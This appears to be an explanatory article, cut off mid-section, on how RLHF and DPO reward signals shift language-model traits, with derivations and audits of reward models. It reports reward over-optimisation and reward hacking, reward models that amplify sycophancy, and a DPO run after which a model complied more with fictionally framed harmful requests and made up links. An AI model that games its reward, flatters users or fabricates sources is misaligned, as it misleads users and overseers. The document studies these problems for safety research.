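# Which behaviours of a language model its reward signal trains, and which it leaves alone

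## How a reward reaches a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers train the network in stages to turn it into an assistant, and in one of the last stages they use a reward, a number that represents how good an answer is. The reward usually comes from a second network, called a reward model, which they have trained on human comparisons of answers. They then use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from scores instead of examples, to make high-scoring answers more common.

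Answers differ in length, tone, accuracy, language, how confident they sound and how much they flatter the user. A reward is a single number that depends on only some of these traits, and training moves those traits in the rewarded direction. Some other traits stay roughly where earlier training left them, while others move because they tend to occur alongside a rewarded trait in the model's answers. A short formula, which follows from how the stages of training fit together, predicts what happens to each trait, at least in an idealised version of training.

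### From text to a reward model

In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as minimising the sum, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and the habits of its text, and its developers have so far expressed no preference among those habits except by choosing the text.

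A base model continues text, which is not quite what a user wants from an assistant. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, and point out that developers often cannot fix it by writing the user's goal into the training objective, since there is no formula for qualities such as whether a joke is funny.

Supervised fine-tuning uses imitation in place of the missing formula. People write or select good answers to sample prompts, and the network trains on these demonstrations. The loss for this stage, given in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), has the same form as the pretraining loss, with demonstrations in place of general text. The network picks up whatever the demonstrations have in common, including traits that nobody intended.

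The other way to handle a goal that has no formula is to learn it from people's judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. The proposal assumes, among other things, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not write a good summary of a legal ruling may still be able to pick the better of two.

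So developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn the choices into scores they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

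The reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, r. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the winner is ahead by 3, and about 3.05 if the winner is behind by 3. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT from the supervised model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). It removed the last layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number.

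The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores for a prompt have no natural zero. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a trait of answers affects their scores. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but the argument applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. A gap between the scores of answers with the trait and answers without it can come only from comparisons that pair one of each. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices perfectly, the answers with the trait get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them in these mixed pairs is above zero. The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so lopsided preferences count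 heavily in the average.

With that weighting, a reward model can score a trait down even when people usually choose it. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, people choose the answer with the trait 60% of the time, and in the tenth they choose it 1% of the time. They choose the trait 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model will score the trait down on average.

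### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The language model in training is called the policy. Write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard objective is to make the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

mean of R(x,y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π‖π₀)

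R is the reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the mean of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

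InstructGPT's developers applied this penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In over-optimisation, as Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes it, the reward keeps climbing during training while the quality people care about rises and then declines. According to Lambert, a higher penalty reduces the problem at a given distance from the reference policy, but may require more training steps.

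A second reason for the penalty would hold even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the policy with the highest mean reward puts all its probability on the single best answer, or on the few that tie for best, because any other answer lowers the average. Researchers who trained for reward without a penalty, in tasks including translation, summarisation and dialogue, got less fluent and more repetitive text. If two top-scoring answers differ only in a trait that the reward does not depend on, the unpenalised objective does not determine how the policy divides its probability between them.

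The optimisation algorithm has varied. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a reasoning model, describes the procedure. The policy produces a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in that case, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable.

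If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If all 16 were correct, every advantage would be 0. Any reward term that is equal for all the sampled answers also drops out, which matters for long lists of grading criteria. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, GRPO is often run with many more answers per prompt than other methods because each answer's advantage depends on the other answers.

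### Covered, correlated and uncovered dimensions

A behavioural dimension is any measurable trait of answers. Formally, it is a function g(x,y) that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, such as the word count, 1 or 0 for a correct or incorrect answer, or the share of words in English. The behaviour of a policy on that dimension is the mean of g over its answers.

A dimension is covered if changing that trait alone would change the reward R, and uncovered if it would not, whether or not the trait changes during training. An uncovered dimension that changes because it goes together with something rewarded is a correlated dimension. Coverage is easier to define than to test, because nobody can, for example, make an answer longer without changing anything else about it. Off-target drift is a change during training in a dimension that nobody meant to change. Correlated dimensions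 are an obvious source, but a covered dimension can also drift this way if the people who compared the answers had a preference that the developers did not notice.

### The optimum, and how fast each dimension moves

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the derivation, which takes three lines. Fix a prompt and define a candidate distribution

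q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R − β log(π/π₀) = β log Z − β log(π/q). Averaged over the policy's answers, the left side is the objective and the right side is β log Z − β KL(π‖q). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore q. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(R/β) and rescales.

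Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two answers to the same prompt earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them after training is the same as under the reference policy.

To see how a dimension's mean moves, let the pressure λ = 1/β rise gradually from zero. The logarithm of an answer's probability then changes at the rate R − mean(R), because the derivative of log Z is the mean reward under the current policy. Multiply by g, average, and the result is

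d mean(g) / dλ = mean(g · (R − mean(R))) = Cov(g, R)

The covariance is positive when answers high on g tend to get more than the average reward, and negative when they tend to get less. All the means are taken under the policy at that value of λ, which at the start is the reference policy. So a reward can shift a dimension without explicitly scoring it if the two vary together in the answers the model already gives.

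In this example, 40% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are accurate and sound confident, 10% are accurate but don't sound confident, 10% sound confident but are inaccurate, and 40% are neither accurate nor confident-sounding. The reward is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and β is 0.5, so accurate answers get a multiplier of exp(2), or about 7.39.

| Answer | Before training | Multiplier | After training |
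|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 40% | 7.39 | 70.5% |
| Accurate only | 10% | 7.39 | 17.6% |
| Confident only | 10% | 1 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 40% | 1 | 9.5% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 88%. Confidence rises from 50% to 73%, although the reward does not depend on it. At the start, accuracy has a covariance of 0.25 with the reward. Confidence has a covariance of 0.15, because 40% of answers are both accurate and confident and chance would give 25%. Confidence therefore rises three fifths as fast as accuracy. Both rise more slowly as accurate answers become more common, because accuracy then varies less between answers. Accuracy stops short of 100% because of the penalty for distance from the reference policy. At 88% accuracy the penalty is 0.16 and the reward net of the penalty is 0.72, whereas at 100% they would be 0.35 and 0.65.

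If the traits are instead independent, with 25% of answers in each row, accuracy still rises to 88% but confidence stays at 50%. If confident answers were more often wrong, with the 40% and 10% shares swapped, confidence would fall to 27%. The same reward can therefore raise, lower or leave unchanged a trait it doesn't cover, depending on the model's habits before training.

Zero covariance at the start is a weaker guarantee than independence, though. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact version of the rule for any fixed amount of pressure, in which the change in g depends on its covariance with the exponential of the scaled reward, not the reward itself. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Suppose half of all answers use bullet points and earn +1 or −1 equally often, while every answer without bullet points earns 0. The average reward is the same for both groups, so the initial covariance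 is zero. At β = 0.5, the share of answers with bullet points still climbs from 50% to 79%, because the exponential raises the weight of answers that score +1 by more than it lowers the weight of those that score −1.

The exact version also contains the variance of the trait under the reference policy, which is tiny when nearly all answers or almost none have the trait. A reward therefore mainly amplifies what the model already does some of the time. If one answer in a thousand is accurate, the reward in the example above raises accuracy only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

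Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, produced 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model answer each prompt N times and kept the answer with the highest reward (best-of-N). Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms the direction of the effect, but it is an easy test for the rule to pass, because best-of-N reweights answers much as the formula does and does not change the model's parameters.

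Under GRPO, the covariance rule applies even without the KL penalty, which brings the rule closer to present practice. In the idealised case where one step changes the logarithm of each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the mean of g changes in proportion to the covariance of g with the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation. The penalty determines how far this process goes, and in much recent work it is weak. *DeepSeek-R1* used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on training models to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty from the objective.

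DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer counted any drift up to that point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds, each run to its optimum, end at the same policy as a single round with β/k. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps make 26 rounds, which would reduce its β of 0.001 to 0.001/26. Real rounds stop before their optimum, so that figure is not exact, but the pull back towards the original model is very slight. The equivalence is also incomplete, because in the paper's experiments resets and a lower β gave matching scores from the reward model, but the runs with resets did clearly better on the true reward, the quality that the reward model is meant to approximate.

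### What sharing parameters does to the rule

The derivation gives every prompt its own freely adjustable distribution over answers, but a real network uses one set of parameters for all prompts. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. An update made for one prompt also changes the answers to others. To first order, a training step on prompt A moves the mean of g on prompt B by the step size times the inner product of the gradient of the mean reward on A and the gradient of the mean of g on B. That product would be zero if each prompt had its own parameters, but it is usually nonzero in a shared network, so a dimension can drift even if its covariance with the reward is zero on every prompt.

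*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) limits this kind of drift in supervised fine-tuning, but the same mathematics of small parameter changes applies to reinforcement learning. The paper measures drift as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on a set of prompts outside the target task. For a small parameter change Δθ, this is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers to those prompts change when the parameters move in each direction. The method then looks for the change that most improves the target task within a fixed limit on drift. Some directions cause almost no drift, but problems arise when the directions that most improve the target task also strongly affect other behaviour.

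The amount of such drift varies in practice. *It's Just a Small Weapon: What Rewarding Misbehavior During RL Does to Character-Trained Models* (2026) examines models that had first been through character training, which instils a set of values and tastes from a written description. Later reinforcement learning often wore away a trained preference for America, whether or not the new reward opposed the character, and even when the training still rewarded following the written description. A trained preference about cheese mostly survived. The covariance rule, applied prompt by prompt, does not predict this difference.

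*Value Drifts* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tracked models' stances on contested topics through supervised fine-tuning and then through preference training on two popular public datasets. The preference training used PPO, DPO and SimPO, the last two of which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Under all three methods, the stances set by supervised fine-tuning stayed largely in place. One possible explanation is that the winning and losing answers in those datasets differed little in stance, so the covariance was near zero and sharing parameters added little. Results from two datasets are not enough to conclude that values are generally safe from this kind of training.

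### A model in which the omitted traits hit the floor

A well-known theoretical result predicts a much worse outcome for dimensions the reward does not cover. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a machine a reward that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and physical limits prevent all of them from rising together forever. The machine then improves its reward in small steps, without limit.

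The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The value to the designer is the sum of the four, and their squares may sum to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which is at the limit and has a value of 16 (this floor and starting point are illustrative, not the paper's). The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a value of 20. Now suppose the reward is only the sum of the first two attributes. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally to stay within the limit, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5). It then reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), where the value is 16 again, and ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the value is 14.1.

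Most of the loss in true value comes late. Between (7, 7, 1, 1) and the end, the reward grows by 1%, from 14 to 14.14, while the true value drops by almost 2. This is the same rise and decline seen in over-optimisation, here derived from a budget.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows more generally that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed budget to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

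Theorem 2 describes how low the value can fall. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable (formally, for every level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set). Then for any incomplete reward and any level of value, however low, optimisation ends up at or below that level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails one can construct an incomplete reward, and a way of maximising it, for which the value keeps returning to some fixed level. The four-attribute example with a floor of 0 illustrates only Theorem 1, since a floor that high limits the loss.

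Whether any of this describes a language model depends on the assumptions, and the fixed budget is the doubtful one. Once a fixed budget binds, more of the rewarded attributes means less of something omitted from the reward, so the covariance between the two has to turn negative. Some traits of answers do compete like that. Under a length cap, caveats leave less room for substance, and no answer can both refuse a request and fulfil it. But accuracy and confidence rose together in the example above, and accuracy and courtesy have no obvious reason to compete. Nor is there much reason to think that a model fresh from pretraining is already at the limit, where every gain needs a loss. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the pessimistic argument to AI agents, with a proof that they will under-invest in whatever their evaluation does not cover, regardless of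 the training method. Finite resources are one of the proof's five axioms, so how well it applies to a particular trait depends on whether that trait draws on the same resource as the rewarded ones.

The other assumption is that the model can move away from its starting point without penalty. The KL penalty matters here, as long as β is not too small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can fall by more than a factor of exp(1/β) at the optimum. At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so a trait that was common beforehand cannot vanish. At β = 0.001 the bound is too loose to be useful, and with frequent resets or no penalty the assumption is nearly true. Even then, the omitted traits need not fall to a minimum, because they move to whatever level they have among the top-scoring answers.

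The KL penalty can also fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the policy can then collect a large reward by shifting a little probability onto extremely overrated answers, which adds little KL divergence. In the formula, Z becomes infinite and there is no optimum.

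One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. The KL penalty resembles this rule only loosely, because it penalizes any movement in the distribution of answers and protects no particular trait. Confidence rose from 50% to 73% with the penalty fully applied. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that keeps one trait from changing, which is a fixed deduction for answers that have the trait. In the accuracy example, the deduction is 0.49 for each confident answer. Confidence then stays at 50%, and accuracy reaches 81% instead of 88%. The correction makes the reward cover a trait it had omitted, but someone must first name the trait and build a detector for it.

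Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the reward. They define each attribute's sensitivity as the value that a small increase adds per unit of budget. They prove that rewarding the J most sensitive attributes increases value near the current state, provided that the machine wastes nothing. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the first two attributes have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the last two about 0.07, so the reward should go to the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. That is the point to stop, but a designer can recognise it only by measuring the two attributes that the reward leaves out.

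## What a single-score reward model was found to score

The covariance rule predicts how training changes a trait if we know how the reward responds to it. With a reward model, nobody knows this in advance, because the network has millions or billions of parameters and outputs only a score. Researchers therefore audit reward models by feeding in answers whose traits they know and comparing the scores.

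*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) audited a popular open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. OpenAssistant had trained the model partly on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which holds 160,800 pairs of conversations that are mostly identical up to the last reply. A person marked the conversation they preferred in each pair, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the goals.

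### Labels and a regression

OpenAssistant had also released an earlier reward model that had not seen Anthropic's pairs, so the audit could compare scores from before and after that training. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo labelled all 321,600 conversations by answering a fixed list of questions about the last reply, most of them true or false. Was it helpful? Was it a refusal? Was it eloquent? The paper calls helpfulness and harmlessness the target features, since the developers wanted the model to learn them, and calls the other 17 spoiler features. Both reward models then scored every conversation, and the researchers fitted a linear regression to each model's scores:

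r(answer) = α(pair) + sum over traits of β(trait) · label(trait) + error

The constant α accounts for everything the two conversations in a pair share, including the prompt. Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's removes α, so the regression in effect predicts the score gap within a pair from the differences in labels. The coefficient β estimates how many points a trait adds when all the other labels are equal.

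| Trait of the last reply | Earlier model | After training on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Positive tone (per step from negative to neutral to positive) | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | −0.92 | −0.61 |
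| Sexually explicit | +0.20 | −0.62 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | +0.50 | −1.10 |

The later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 2.09 points for harmlessness give an answer an 89% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. So training on Anthropic's pairs had the effect its developers intended on harmlessness, but it reversed the sign for privacy violations and explicit content.

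Style still has a large effect on the score. Eloquence and a positive tone together add 1.58 points, while helpfulness adds 1.08. If the effects simply add up, as the regression assumes, an eloquent, positive but unhelpful reply scores half a point more than a plain, neutral but helpful one.

### Where the scores and the people disagreed

The later model gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on these pairs. The earlier model did so in 43%. In 8% of the pairs, the earlier model's scores matched the person's choice and the later model's did not.

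Even a perfect reward model will disagree with some human choices. If people would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, it ranks A higher and still misses 40% of the individual choices. The dataset also has many close calls, since GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. It is hard to say which reply is better in one pair, where a user asks about shooting holes in a Chinese flag. One reply says "sure" and then suggests finding another form of expression, while the other tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government.

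In the remaining 27% of pairs, the labels favoured one answer. Where both reward models had agreed with the person's choice, the labels favoured that choice in 86% of pairs. Where both had preferred the other answer, the labels favoured the person's choice in only 34%, so GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the person too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned a similar notion of helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps from similar pretraining text, but they could not check this because they had no access to that text. Careless human choices would produce the same pattern, so the 26% can't be read simply as the reward model's error rate.

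The researchers also tested how the later model responds to wording. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite 1% of the pairs, instructing it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning. The share of pairs whose scores matched the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Of the traits they relabelled after rewriting, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a pair's scores switching from agreeing to disagreeing with the human choice rose by roughly a tenth when the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected answer more positive.

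### Why a coefficient is not a cause

The coefficient for coherence is −0.38, although 87% of the answers people preferred were coherent and only 80% of the rejected ones were. The negative sign more likely comes from overlap between the labels than from incoherence raising an answer's score. Coherent answers are usually helpful too, so the helpfulness coefficient can account for most of the advantage the two traits share. The coefficient for coherence then depends on the unusual answers that have one trait without the other.

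Coefficients therefore depend on which other traits are on the list. The *SEAL* list does not include length. If eloquent answers tend to be longer, some of the 0.81 points for eloquence may be due to length, and the regression cannot separate the two.

The labels are also a weak point. When Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of the data with two smaller language models, their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and to a lesser extent on helpfulness. On eloquence and tone, the two spoiler features with the largest positive coefficients, the correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's labels was sometimes zero.

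### Pairs that differ in one trait

An experiment can get closer to causes by changing one trait of an answer and holding the rest fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to add the trait. Because rewriting can also change an answer in incidental ways, the method, called RATE, uses a second rewrite to produce a version without the trait. The researchers compared the scores of the two rewritten versions and asked three people which was better, taking the majority view.

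The scores of four open reward models, all trained on a large public collection of preference data called Skywork, went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five traits. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%.

A strong lean towards a trait isn't necessarily a mistake. The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists too, and the disagreement rate was only about 15%, the lowest of the five. For sycophancy, the models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so they disagreed with the majority about 40% of the time. Three commercial language models, tested as judges that pick a winner directly, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

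Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred averaged −0.12 for human judgements and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

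Part of that amplification could come from counting wins. If a reward model learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly, it would score jargon 0.18 points higher, so between two otherwise equal answers, the one with jargon would win 100% of the time. How far reinforcement learning then pushes the trait depends on the size of the lead. At β = 0.5, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of using jargon by about 1.4. At β = 0.001, the same lead would eliminate nearly all answers without jargon at the optimum.

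The rewrites also don't isolate a trait perfectly. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on a mix of ordinary comparisons and these new pairs, in which the answer with the trait always loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two traits the models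 had not been scoring too highly. Penalising a trait helps only if the reward model scores it too highly, so the human judgements matter as much as the rewritten pairs.

### Traits that nobody listed

Both audits start from a list of traits that somebody wrote, so neither measures a trait missing from the list, however strongly it affects the score. One alternative, covered in the next section, is to score every token in the reward model's vocabulary. Another is to derive the list from the model's internal activations.

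Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM along these lines. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses another network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single recognisable idea. The researchers trained one on activity halfway through Meta's Llama 3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for a given text. They discarded the later layers and trained the rest on human comparisons to give the score

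r = sum over features of activation · weight

This breakdown is exact, unlike the *SEAL* regression, which has an error term. Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight, so inactive features contribute nothing.

The researchers then had GPT-4o name the features by reading the texts that activate them. It linked a feature with a weight of +0.00080 to calculations and programming, and one with a weight of −0.00088 to harmful advice. It named a third feature, with a weight of +0.00071, "ethical considerations", but one of that feature's three sample texts is a stock closing line that invites further questions. The feature may therefore respond partly to polite endings, and a name based on a few texts is only a guess at what raises the score.

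Zhang and colleagues also manually multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly moved. This confirms that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers. The effect on the score follows from the formula.

Making SARM interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an ordinary reward model trained on Skywork data. A version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the sparse autoencoder scored 68.4.

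All three audits scored a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution, without training a policy. A proof covered in a later section shows that such tests can miss drift in the answers a trained policy writes.

### Auditing the comparisons before training

DPO has no reward model, so an audit has to examine the comparisons themselves. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, then trained the policy to check their predictions. The dataset they examined, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs and is part of the open training data for the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The work comes from Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product.

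The researchers ran both answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder and recorded which features were more active in the preferred answer. They grouped related features into clusters, and grouped the pairs by the topics that came up in either answer. The topic grouping ignored which answer was preferred, so that it could not itself create the result. For each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a cluster of features appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference measured on the rest of the data. The subtraction matters because preferred answers may activate more features in every group simply by being longer.

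Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions of changes on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), which they attribute partly to the small size of many prompt clusters, often about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

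An R² of 0.9 is high, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same sparse autoencoder measured both the predictions and the outcomes, so neither would include a trait that its features miss.

The more useful result is a set of behaviours few people would have thought to test for. In some pairs, the prompt placed a harmful request in a fictional world without ethics, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests, but it also refused fewer harmless ones, so the change was partly a general shift towards compliance. Ai2 (2026) notes in its own account of the work that training which improves a model overall might still weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

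Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a blog post about the paper, explains that sycophancy increased only in replies to pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, where the model now praised the user. The model also gave many more links on sensitive topics, and the researchers found that almost all were made up. One cluster of preference pairs involved fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answer was a vivid version and the rejected one a polite refusal, and after DPO the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically.

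The researchers could not always remove a behaviour they had found in the data. They tried filtering out the responsible examples and subtracting a feature's activation from the reward. The subtraction resembles the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived. For safeguards, it was the most consistent method across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at increasing refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Formatting habits were harder to change one at a time. When the researchers targeted only bold text, for example, the use of other embellishments such as emoji and tables usually fell too, because these habits go together in the model's answers.

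The behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to suppress. The best available intervention reduced all four that the researchers targeted, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the made-up links. Even after they removed the objectionable fan fiction from the preference data, DPO made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage. They suggest that the model learned to write such stories from that data, and that other, related preference pairs then strengthened the behaviour.

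## Values that a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually start a reward model from an existing language model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and then train it on human comparisons. When few of those comparisons bear on a question, the reward model's score probably comes from what the network learned before that training.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited values in the words that reward models score highly when a prompt asks what is good. They found a consistent difference between reward models built from Gemma, Google's family of open models, and those built from Meta's Llama.

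### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier paper by mostly the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, emoji and scraps of computer code, so most of them make no sense as answers. The audits in the previous section could only find traits that somebody had listed or that a sparse autoencoder had picked out. This search requires no such list, and it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers that are one token long.

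One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", with "wonder" and "hope" also near the top. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, while most of the Llama-based model's went to fragments of code.

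Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers attribute this to the preference data, in which such words are probably overrepresented in rejected answers, so not every oddity in a reward model comes from its base model.

The 2025 paper covered ten open reward models, chosen from the high scorers on RewardBench. Whether two models shared a base accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly they ranked the tokens. The effect of the base model is hard to separate from that of benchmark position, because the three highest-ranked models on the benchmark all used Gemma. When Christian and colleagues put base model, developer, size and benchmark position into one regression, benchmark position accounted for nearly all the variation the regression explained, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

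### Agency and communion

The 2026 paper examined a narrower question in the same ten models. Psychologists often sort human concerns into agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (relationships with others). An existing dictionary, which experts compiled and validated, lists words for each, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion. Many entries are stems followed by a wildcard, such as "win*". The researchers wrote out the completions by hand, because an automatic search would have counted "winter" as an agency word.

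The researchers also used 54 versions of the prompt, to make sure that the result did not depend on one phrasing. Half were about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst. For each prompt and reward model, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

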